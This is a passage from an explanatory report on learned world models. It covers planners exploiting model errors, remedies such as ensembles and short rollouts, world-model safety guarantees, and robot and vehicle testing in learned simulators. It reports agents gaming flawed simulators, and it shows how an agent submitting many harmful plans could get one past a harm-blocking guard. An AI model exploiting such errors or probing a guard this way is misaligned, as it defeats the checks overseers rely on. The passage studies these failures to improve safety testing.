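Planning with a partly wrong model is still useful. If the plans' true values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears to be worth 4.6 on average and is really worth 2.3, which is much better than picking at random. Real plans also share many steps, so their errors are not independent and the search has fewer separate chances to find a large overestimate. But some plans have larger errors than others, and a search for the highest estimate favours the plans that the model predicts least reliably.

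The false corridor program, in which any push in cell 4 opens the door, is wrong for only 3 of the 180 combinations of state and action, or less than 2 per cent. But a planner using this program to get the door open chooses one of those three whenever the token reaches cell 4 in the dark, because the program predicts that pushing at once will open the door sooner than waiting for the lamp.

In this corridor the mistake does little harm. A planner that looks again after every step will keep pushing until the lamp comes on, after at most three failed pushes, and will lose no time compared with waiting. But if a push in the dark jammed the lock permanently, the same planner would jam it the first time it arrived with the lamp off.

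*Model exploitation* happens when a planner chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that every imperfect model, however accurate, is exploitable unless it still ranks all policies correctly or all policies have the same value. Allowing only nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out exploitation.

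The proof uses the fact that policies can change by tiny amounts. If different small changes are improvements in the model and in the environment, some change will raise the predicted reward and lower the real one. But the theorem doesn't show how large the loss is, or whether a planner would ever come across the policies before and after that change, so by itself it is a weak reason to distrust an accurate model.

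### Extinguished fireballs and a teleporting box

The best-known case is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which shares its title with the survey cited earlier. They trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. A network learned to simulate the game from 10,000 episodes of random play, and the agent then trained entirely inside that simulation.

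In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some episodes of the learned game. When a fireball began to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the agent had access to the network's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the predictions.

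Their remedy was to make the learned game more random. The network predicts a range of possible next moments, and a temperature setting controls how widely the software samples from it.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, because the sampling always chose the most likely outcome and missed the rarer one in which a fireball forms. More randomness brought the fireballs back and made tricks that depend on exact predictions unreliable, but too much randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from. Choosing the best temperature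 requires the real-game scores in the right-hand column, and therefore playing the real game. Those scores also varied a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of 556 at the best temperature.

Larger models have the same problem. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter video model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 16.5 hours of recordings from a humanoid robot. The task was to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. A policy trained inside the model learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into its grasp. It also learned to pull the box towards the hand from a distance, without touching it.

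### Keeping predictions close to real observations

The most direct way to limit accumulated error is to keep rollouts short. In MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, each rollout starts from a state the agent actually visited and ends after a few steps. The agent gets plenty of simulated experience by running many of these rollouts, and each prediction stays within a few steps of a real observation. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit on rollout length as MBPO's way of controlling the model's bias.

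How short is short enough? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact answer for the worst case. Suppose an engineer will tolerate a wrong ranking only if the model's preference or the real difference is at most $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no worse misranking can occur if the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

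For $\varepsilon = 1$ and a model error of 1 per cent, this is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01 per cent extends it to 101 steps, so a model a hundred times as accurate allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

Short rollouts are still in use. In *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), a driving policy first trains on 100,000 imagined episodes, each six steps (three seconds) long, and then trains further in a conventional simulator. A short rollout leaves out later rewards, so the agent has to estimate them separately, as TD-MPC2 does, and the estimate can be wrong too. Short rollouts also don't help with an error that the planner can exploit in one step, such as the push in the dark.

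Replanning after each observation also limits how much errors accumulate, because every new plan starts from what the agent observed. It takes computing time at every step, and it helps only if the agent can recover from its last action. In Schema's ablation, removing the stop after a wrong prediction did more damage than removing any other part.

In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Mirror, an agent that replans repeatedly as it acts. A video model generates the next moments of an expert's attempt at the task, and an inverse model infers which action would produce them. Each new plan depends only on the frames the agent has observed, so mistakes in one plan don't carry over into the next. Mirror also samples plans that resemble expert play instead of searching for the plan with the highest predicted reward, which makes it much less likely to choose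 a plan that only scores well because the model is wrong. However, it needs a video model that can already predict how an expert would do the task.

### Avoiding what the model doesn't know

A planner can also try to stay away from actions whose effects the model can't predict. The usual method is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same recordings from different random starting points, and to treat disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. MOPO (2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat r$:

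$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the estimated uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it is penalized. MOPO sets $u$ to the largest uncertainty estimate from any network in the ensemble. Suppose one plan has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, and another has 7 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the second plan scores higher, 6.5 to 6. MOReL, from the same year, is stricter. Where the networks disagree by more than a threshold, it replaces the prediction with a state that the agent can never leave, so a plan that goes there earns nothing more. MOReL also proves a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

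*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) points out that avoiding uncertain regions limits generalisation. Much of a model's value is in finding plans that nobody recorded. For example, a cautious planner would never try pushing the door in the dark, even if that would open it.

A more serious problem is that an ensemble can agree and be wrong. Write the prediction of network $i$ as

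$$\hat y_i = y + b + e_i$$

where $y$ is the truth, $b$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_i$ is the network's own. Disagreement measures only the spread of the $e_i$. If $b$ is 3 and the individual errors are around 0.1, the ensemble looks accurate to 0.1 and is off by 3.

Shared errors are common because the networks usually have the same design and learn from the same recordings. Five searches for the shortest program that fits the corridor film would all return the false door rule. Giving each network a different random sample of the recordings wouldn't help, since no sample would include a push in the dark. Confounding is even worse, because more data would make all the networks in the pedestrian example more certain that braking causes people to step out. An ensemble is therefore useful for detecting thin data, but it is poor at detecting misleading data. To detect the corridor's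 problem, someone has to deliberately include a rival rule, such as the one that requires the lamp.

### Correcting the model where the planner exploits it

One advantage of model exploitation is that it shows engineers which errors matter. Amigo and colleagues took the policies that had learned to teleport the box and ran them on the real robot, where the box stayed on the table. They added these recordings to the training data, trained the model further, and used the policy to search for new exploits. Seven rounds of this produced 4.4 hours of recordings. In the examples they show, the corrected model no longer teleports the box or pulls it through the air.

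This is the only remedy here that supplies what the original recordings lacked. It also requires running a policy on real equipment when one already suspects the policy is wrong, which is acceptable for a slow robot and a box but not for a car among pedestrians. An eighth round might still have found something. The team did not report how well the robot did without the corrections, so the benefit to the final policy is unclear.

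*RENEW* tries to correct the model without new recordings. A person compares two imagined trajectories and chooses the more realistic one. Training then makes the model assign that trajectory a higher probability. The question has to be about realism, because if people were asked which trajectory better reaches the exit of a maze, they might well choose one that goes through a wall.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues start the trajectories in states where the members of an ensemble disagree. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, or to 93.2 per cent when the starting states were chosen at random. But each comparison gives little information. Learning a model from scratch took about a million of them to match 1,000 recorded transitions. A program that knew the true rules judged every comparison, so the experiments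 don't show how well people would do. People are good at noticing that a box has teleported, but they can't tell by looking whether a push in the dark should open a door.

### Agents trained inside a learned model

Despite all this, some policies trained only inside a learned model now work on real robots. Besides the humanoid, Amigo and colleagues trained a robot arm to do Push-T and a four-legged robot to push a cube into a small football goal. They trained each policy from scratch, without imitation learning, then tested it ten times on the real robot.

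| Task | Recordings behind the model | Their method | PPO in the same model | Imitation of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 4 hours | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | not tested |
| Cube into goal | 12 hours | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10, by an easier standard |
| Grasp and lift a box | 20.9 hours | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learns by trying actions and measuring how much reward follows. The team's method also calculates how a small change to each action would alter the reward. Doing this through a large video model would take too much computing, so the method uses a small Dreamer-type model for the calculation and the large one to generate the frames. Policies trained with the small model alone never succeeded on any task. In one of the small model's rollouts, the cube kept appearing out of nowhere.

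The evidence that training in the model beats imitation is weak for the humanoid, because 8 successes in ten attempts can't be distinguished from 7. The evidence is stronger for the cube, which the imitating policy never got fully into the goal. The humanoid's policy was trained inside the model, but earlier versions of that policy had gathered some of the model's data on the real robot.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of episodes, in a much longer task and with a model that never received fresh data. Hafner and colleagues took several steps to keep the policy from exploiting the model's errors. Every imagined rollout starts from a recorded situation, and training penalises the policy for straying far from how the recorded players behaved. The model's predictions can depend on the agent's actions but not on its current task, since otherwise the model might predict a diamond just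 because the task was to find one. They also trained the model on ordinary stretches of play, because a model trained mostly on successful ones would overestimate the chance of success.

Mirror has since overtaken it, obtaining diamonds nearly eight times as often with the same kind of recordings and no practice in the game. Mirror doesn't train inside a world model, so an agent can evidently reach this level from recordings without imagined practice.

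In March 2026, the company comma.ai released a new version of its driver-assistance software. According to its announcement, *openpilot 0.11*, a world model generated both the video and the driving plans used in training. The company believes this is the first robotics agent trained entirely in a learned simulation and shipped to users.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Training an agent without a built-in world model does not always avoid these problems, because the agent may learn a model anyway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and many successful agents go directly from observations to actions. But *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of many-step goals has learned the environment's transition rule, in the sense that one can calculate the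 rule from the agent's choices.

They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences.
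- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. (This $\delta$ is a failure rate, not the model error used earlier.)

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose a spring closes the corridor's door after every push, and the door jams on one push in ten even with the lamp on. The agent must choose between two goals: that at most $k$ of its next 100 pushes with the lamp on open the door, or that more than $k$ do. It can't influence the jams, so a competent agent must pick whichever is more likely. It will choose "more than $k$" for low $k$ and switch at about $k = 90$. The switching point shows that the door opens about nine times in ten, without anyone looking inside the agent.

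For small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error in the recovered probabilities scales as

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{n}$$

In the example, the $1/n$ term is there because 100 pushes can only locate the switch to the nearest hundredth. The other term is there because an imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two alternatives are almost equally likely. Making the goals four times as long quarters the $1/n$ term and halves the other. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it maintains the same relative performance on long enough goals.

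The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing any transition probabilities. Rare events are also a problem, because an error of 0.001 is negligible for a door that opens nine times in ten but can hide an accident that happens once in a thousand trials. The proof doesn't cover hidden state like the corridor's counter, and it doesn't show that the agent contains a separate model that an engineer could find and inspect.

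Real agents also do very well at some goals and very badly at others, which violates the last assumption. Richens and colleagues could still recover the rules in experiments with such agents, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Together with the results on identifiability, the theorem limits what an agent can learn from recordings. If two environments with clearly different rules produce the same recordings, no agent trained on those recordings alone can be reliably competent at long goals in both, because its choices would have to reveal two different sets of rules at once. Leaving out the world model therefore doesn't make up for gaps in what the recordings cover.

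### Resting safety on a world model

Some researchers want to use a world model to decide which actions an AI system is allowed to take. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out one such plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the system.

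The proof applies only to the model. A verifier given the false corridor program could prove that a push in the dark meets the specification "the door is open after one step". The proof would be valid, but the door would stay closed. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that the physical world is too complicated, and our measurements of it too incomplete, for strong proofs about what an AI system will do there. He thinks the most we could get is guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

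Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the model. They answer that the model only has to cover what matters for the specification in a particular use, and that it can represent its own uncertainty. In the corridor, one could replace the door rule with "a push in the dark may or may not open the door". The verifier could then approve only plans that work either way, such as waiting for the lamp, and its proofs would be true. This seems right, but someone first has to notice that the rule is uncertain. A model that allows for everything its builders are unsure about may also leave the verifier able to prove very little. The approach looks most promising for confined systems with well-understood physics, and least promising where the rules are inferred from video.

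Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025 as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. It would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories by their probability. Among other things, it could act as a guard for an ordinary agent, by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high:

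$$p(\text{harm} \mid a) = \sum_T p(T \mid \text{data})\; p(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Keeping many theories $T$ avoids the overconfidence of a planner with a single model, but the planner's choice then depends heavily on how probable each theory was before the observations. Suppose two theories fit the corridor film equally well, and in one of them a push in the dark jams the lock for good. If that theory takes 10 more bits to write down than the other, a preference for short theories makes it about a thousand times less probable. The guard would then put the risk at 0.1 per cent and probably allow the push.

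Related work by Bengio and others on guarding against harm from agents suggests a more cautious rule, judging an action by the most alarming theory that is still reasonably plausible. If "plausible" includes theories a thousand times less probable than the best one, the guard blocks the push. It would also block many harmless actions, because almost any action ends badly under some slightly longer theory. The rule also works only if the true theory is among the candidates and didn't start with a negligible probability.

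A guard of this kind is subject to the selection effect too. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, independently of the others. An agent that submits a single harmful plan will almost certainly be stopped, but one that submits a thousand different harmful plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. How safe the guard is therefore depends on how many attempts the agent gets and whether anybody investigates the rejected plans.

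## Testing robots and vehicles for safety in a learned simulator

Engineers can also use a world model to test a policy that they trained some other way. One reason is that testing on real robots takes a lot of human work. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GigaWorld-1* that testing a robot policy called OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts. Somebody has to watch the robot and put the objects back each time. Other tests, such as finding out whether a robot arm stops when a hand gets in its way, are too dangerous to run on real equipment. Simulators built from the equations of physics avoid the danger, but somebody has to model every object and surface in them, whereas a world model can start from a photograph.

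A learned simulator is useful for safety testing only if the policy fails in it where the real robot would fail. Most studies have instead measured whether the simulator ranks policies in the right order, which is easier.

### How a test works

Most research groups use roughly this procedure:

1. Photograph a real scene with the robot's cameras and write an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate".
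2. Give both to the policy, which chooses a short series of movements.
3. Give the movements to the world model, which generates what the cameras would see next.
4. Show the generated frames to the policy, let it choose its next movements, and continue until the task ends or time runs out.
5. Have a person or an AI model watch the video and judge the outcome.
6. Run the same policy from the same starting scenes on a real robot and compare the results.

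Because the policy reacts to generated frames, one wrong frame can lead it to do something it would never do in reality. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in training the simulator. A model trained only to continue real frames drifts when it has to continue its own. Training it on its own frames keeps the video plausible but weakens its response to actions, because the recorded next frame shows what the action did in the real scene, while the model's own frame shows a slightly different scene. As a compromise, they add noise to real frames, let the model partly remove it, and use the results as the model's history. This history contains some of the model's own errors but stays close to the recording.

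Judging the video is also difficult. If a cup vanishes from the robot's grip because the world model made a mistake, a judge who can only answer "success" or "failure" will blame the policy. Jeon and colleagues instead ask a vision-language model for a score from 0 to 5. It checks for such glitches in the view from the robot's wrist, where they are most common, and measures progress in the two fixed camera views. The policy gets credit for whatever it achieved before the glitch. This is fair when comparing policies, but inadequate for a safety test, because it remains unknown whether the robot would have dropped the cup.

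Ma and colleagues have people compare each generated run with the real one. A run scores 3 if the outcome is right and the video is good, 2 if the outcome is right but the video is distorted, 1 if the outcome is wrong but the video is convincing, and 0 if the outcome is wrong and the video is bad. They found that a good test depends more on the simulator following the robot's actions accurately over a long run than on realistic pictures over a short one.

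### How closely the results match real trials

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's video generator Veo to respond to the movements of a two-armed robot. The paper checks the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better and which changes to a scene would hurt performance most.

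They also used it to look for unsafe behaviour, including behaviour that is unsafe because of what an object is, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. Such tests can expose a dangerous policy, but measuring how many dangerous behaviours they miss would require staging the same hazards with a real robot.

Jeon and colleagues started their simulations from the first camera images of trials in RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots. They tested eight policies in a total of 4,186 runs, each lasting 30 simulated seconds. The policies' simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

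Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, also used RoboArena and got a correlation of 0.983. Their test was easier because the simulator replayed the actions from each real trial, so the policy never had to react to generated frames. Those actions also contain clues about the outcome. If a gripper goes back and closes a second time, it probably missed the first time.

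Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built a separate small model for each task. For each real-world task they used about 600 short recordings, which took one person around six hours to collect. They tested four types of policy at several stages of training, from 20 starting positions per task, both in the simulator and on real robots. The results agreed closely, although policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator on every task except pushing a T-shaped block. They argue that the simulator is still useful for choosing between policies, since one that does *substantially* better there will probably do better in reality. The starting positions all came from the range covered in training, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

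*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned world model with LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, by running eight policies from 300 starting states in each. The world model ranked all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO, and its scores were always within 7 percentage points of LIBERO's. Another video model, tested for comparison, had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO but underrated the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Underrating good policies is less dangerous than overrating them, but it could lead a team to reject its best one.

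The results vary more in *BWM* (2026), which compares six world models with the physics simulator RoboTwin. The correlations ranged from 0.483 for a version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 to 0.986 for Ctrl-World, and the paper's own model scored 0.978. Each correlation is based on only five policies, trained on 10 to 100 per cent of the same data.

| Study | Compared with | Policies | Correlation | Average error in success rate |
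|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robots | 8 | Ranking predicted accurately | – |
| Jeon and colleagues | Real robots | 8 | 0.989 | – |
| Tu and colleagues | Real robots, with recorded actions | 6 | 0.983 | 2.4 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Real robots | 4 types, at several stages | Strong | Slightly too high on 3 of 4 tasks |
| Davies and colleagues, PrimeSim | LIBERO simulator | 8 | 0.99 | 2.8 points |
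| The same study, comparison model | LIBERO simulator | 8 | 0.91 | 8.3 points |
| *BWM*, six models | RoboTwin simulator | 5 | 0.483 to 0.986 | – |

The last three rows show how well one simulator imitates another. LIBERO and RoboTwin calculate friction and contact from simplified equations, so a world model could match them perfectly and still mispredict how a real gripper behaves.

A second simulator is still a useful check on a policy trained inside the first, because the policy may have learned to exploit the first one's errors. Davies and colleagues trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps. Its success rate was then 71.9 per cent in PrimeSim and 73.2 per cent in LIBERO, which shows no sign of exploitation, but the training was short.

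### Failures that never appear

*BWM* also includes a test on a real robot arm, with much worse results. One policy attempted six tasks 25 times each, on the robot and in several world models. The world models included two versions of BWM, one trained only on successful recordings and one also trained on failures. The table gives the policy's success rates in per cent.

| Task | Real robot | Ctrl-World | WorldGym | BWM, successes only | BWM, with failures |
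|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 64 | 76 | 72 | 100 | 88 |
| Open a drawer | 56 | 80 | 76 | 80 | 80 |
| Stack cups | 52 | 56 | 24 | 64 | 44 |
| Push a ball into a box | 32 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
| Push a block off a platform | 64 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 36 | 80 | 100 | 84 | 24 |
| Average | 51 | 79 | 78 | 87 | 59 |

The real robot failed about half the time. The version of BWM trained on successes showed it failing 13 per cent of the time, probably for the same reason that models in *WorldOracle* showed grippers lifting fruit they had missed. Adding failed runs to the training data cut the average error per task from 37 points to 15. But the improved model still overestimated success at folding towels and opening drawers by 24 points.

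Ctrl-World had the highest correlation in the RoboTwin comparison, 0.986, but here its correlation with the real robot was about 0.19. The first figure compares policies and the second compares tasks for a single policy, and the model had also been retrained on new recordings. Still, the contrast shows that a correlation from one setting is a poor guide to the correlation in another. Yang reports in *WorldGym* that success rates in that model correlate highly with real ones, yet in this test the model showed the robot wiping the whiteboard successfully every time, while the real robot succeeded 9 times in 25.

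Filming failures is slow and can damage equipment, so Tu and colleagues tried to teach their model about failure without any film of it. They altered the actions from successful recordings, for example by making the gripper open too early, and the model generated several videos of what would happen next. Two AI judges scored each video, one for whether the robot made the altered movements and the other for whether the result was physically plausible, and training favoured the videos with higher scores. After this training, a cup fell when the gripper let go, whereas before it could stay hanging in the air.

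Both judges were necessary. With only the plausibility judge, the model tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, since a still scene breaks no physical laws. The robot moved correctly with only the movement judge, but objects behaved oddly. Even when used together, the judges can only rule out outcomes that look wrong. If a gripper closes 5 mm off centre, the cup might slip or hold, and both would look plausible. Determining which would happen requires real recordings of similar grasps.

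### Why a high correlation doesn't establish safety

Suppose that five policies really fail 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent of the time, and that a simulator shows 60 per cent of the failures as successes. If it makes no other mistakes, it reports the following:

| Policy | Real failure rate | Failure rate in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.8% |
| B | 4% | 1.6% |
| C | 6% | 2.4% |
| D | 8% | 3.2% |
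| E | 10% | 4.0% |

The correlation is exactly 1 because every simulated rate is 0.4 times the real one. A team that wants the best policy will correctly choose A. But if the safety requirement is a failure rate below 5 per cent, all five policies pass in the simulator, including three whose real failure rates are too high.

Correlation also depends on how different the policies are. The eight policies in the PrimeSim study had success rates from 29 to 85 per cent in LIBERO, so errors of a few points could hardly change their order. If the policies' true rates have a standard deviation of $s$ and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of $e$, the expected correlation is about

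$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With $s = 20$ points and $e = 3$, the correlation is 0.99. But a company choosing between finished products might compare policies whose failure rates differ by only a point or two. With $s = 2$ and the same simulator, the correlation falls to 0.55.

Passing many tests in a simulator is weak evidence that a policy is safe if the simulator misses real failures. When a policy passes $n$ independent tests in a row, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1 per cent, but only for failures *in the simulator*. The real rate could be as high as 0.25 per cent if the simulator reproduces 40 per cent of real failures, or 10 per cent if it reproduces 1 per cent of them. More runs in the same simulator wouldn't reveal what share it misses.

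This happened with the block in the *BWM* test. Three of the models in the table showed success in all 25 attempts, which limits the simulated failure rate to about 11 per cent. The real robot failed in 9 of 25 attempts, or 36 per cent.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Engineers can measure a simulator's bias by running some of the same tests in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a large number $N$ of simulated runs with a small number $n$ of *pairs*, each consisting of one scene tested both ways. Let $f$ be 1 if the policy fails in the simulator and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the real robot. The corrected failure rate is

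$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated runs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{average error in the pairs}}$$

The scenes for both parts have to be random samples of the scenes in which the policy will operate. For example, policy A fails 0.8 per cent of the time in a very large simulated sample. In 500 pairs, it fails 10 times in reality and 4 times in the simulator. The average error is $(10-4)/500$, or 1.2 per cent, so the corrected failure rate is $0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0$ per cent.

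The real trials alone would have given the same estimate here, since 10 failures in 500 is also 2 per cent. The simulator makes the estimate more precise, but only if the simulated robot fails in the same *scenes* as the real one.

| Evidence | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 500 real trials alone | 0.63 points |
| Pairs, with all 4 simulated failures in scenes where the robot really failed | 0.49 points |
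| Pairs, with 2 of the 4 in such scenes | 0.63 points |
| Pairs, with none in such scenes | 0.75 points |

In the best case, the 500 pairs are worth about 830 real trials. In the worst case, the engineer would have done better to ignore the simulator, even though it produces as many failures as expected from one that misses 60 per cent of real failures. A correlation of 0.99 between policies doesn't show which case applies, because it comes from averages over many scenes.

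Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, using 60 pairs at a time. When the correlation between paired results was 0.72, the method needed about 25 per cent fewer real trials to reach the same precision. At 0.59 it needed about 20 per cent fewer, and at −0.05 it saved none. More simulated runs helped only up to a point, since they can't reduce the uncertainty in the correction. In one experiment, the benefit had levelled off by 5,000 runs.

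To improve the match, they ran the simulator from 20 slightly different positions around each real starting position and averaged the results, because a tiny difference in where an object lies can decide whether a grasp works. They used a conventional physics simulator, but suggest measuring the same scene-by-scene agreement for video world models. This would be more useful for safety than most of the correlations in the earlier table.

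The correction applies to only one policy. If engineers retrain that policy, they need new pairs, because it may fail in new situations, which the simulator may reproduce better or worse than the old ones.

### Failures too rare to appear in the pairs

Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 real runs. There is about a 95 per cent chance that 500 real trials will include no failures. If the simulator shows none in those scenes either, the correction is zero and the simulator's estimate stands, however wrong it is. The usual standard error is also zero, because every paired difference is zero, so the correction appears to be exact.

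The method of Badithela and colleagues avoids that mistake because its margins of error are valid for small samples, but with so few trials those margins are wide. With no failures in 500 real trials, the failure rate could still be about 0.6 per cent, or 60 times the true rate in this example. Showing directly that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 real trials without a failure.

One way round this is to test rare situations deliberately and then account for how rare they are. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once in 10,000 approaches to a crossing, and the car fails to stop for a dummy in 5 of 100 staged trials. The estimated risk from this source is

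$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{5}{100} = 5 \text{ in a million approaches}$$

The pairs now contain failures, so they can show whether the simulator misses them. But the calculation covers only hazards that people thought to stage, and depends on a good estimate of how often each one occurs. Badithela and colleagues mention a related technique from earlier work on self-driving cars, *importance sampling*, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then gives them less weight. They note that its guarantees are biased if the simulator's mix of situations differs from the real one.

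It also helps to measure something that every trial produces, such as the smallest distance between the car and the dummy. If the simulator's distances are consistently half a metre too large, a few dozen pairs of simulated and real trials can be enough to detect the error, even if none ends in a collision.

### Simulated driving

Rare failures matter especially in driving, and developers of self-driving cars have started to build their own world models. In 2023, the British company Wayve published GAIA-1, which generates driving video from earlier video, text and the car's actions. GAIA-2, from 2025, produces matching views from several cameras and lets an engineer control the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. Later that year, Wayve presented GAIA-3 as a tool for safety evaluation. It can replay a recorded drive with the test car on a different path and the rest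 of the scene unchanged.

Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3 and generates camera images and readings for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and its users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. The elephant scene is a reasonable test of whether the car notices something strange and slows down, but much weaker evidence of how often the car would hit an elephant, since nobody has real trials to pair with the simulated ones.

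The behaviour of other road users is especially hard to simulate. If they keep to their recorded paths, they can't react to the test car. A driver who would really have slowed down may then hit a test car from behind because it braked earlier than the car in the recording. If the world model generates their reactions instead, it has to learn them from logs, which may be confounded. A simulator that had learned the false rule from the pedestrian example would penalise a car for braking.

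Vehicle regulations already deal with part of this problem. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, allows manufacturers to use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to create on a track. They must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the situation being tested, and how its results compare with physical tests. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, requires a broader *credibility assessment*. The manufacturer must document the simulator's assumptions and limits, check that the software calculates correctly, compare its results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. UN guidelines for testing automated vehicles summarise credibility as five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what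 expertise its users need, and whether it suits the purpose.

The most important of these requirements for a learned simulator is to show validity for each situation. A model may apply dry-road braking to an icy road, so agreement with dry-road tests shouldn't count towards approval for ice. Other requirements are harder to meet than with a conventional simulator. An engineer can normally change the tyre friction in a physics simulator and see how much the results depend on it, but a video model has no friction setting. Retraining the model also produces a different simulator, so the earlier comparisons with physical tests may no longer hold.

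### Looking for danger without causing it

Developers argue that a learned simulator lets them test, thousands of times, situations they could never responsibly create in the real world. Simulation also saves resources. Jeon and colleagues repeated the RoboArena comparison for eight policies in about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out that policies trained by imitation often fail when the lighting changes, an extra object appears or the target is in a new place, and that it is hard to predict which change will cause trouble.

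This is a good argument for using simulators to *find* failures. Engineers can use a simulated failure to decide what to test next, then recreate the situation with a foam block or a dummy and see whether the real robot fails too. A false alarm wastes an afternoon of testing, but if the robot does fail, they can fix the policy before anybody gets hurt and add the recording to the simulator's training data.

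Even a simulator that misses most failures can be useful in this way. If a weakness causes ten failures and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of appearing in the simulator, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will appear. This calculation does not hold when the simulator misses the same kind of failure every time, as several did with the block on the platform. Staged tests should therefore include the failures the simulator found and a random sample of the hazards it rated as safe.

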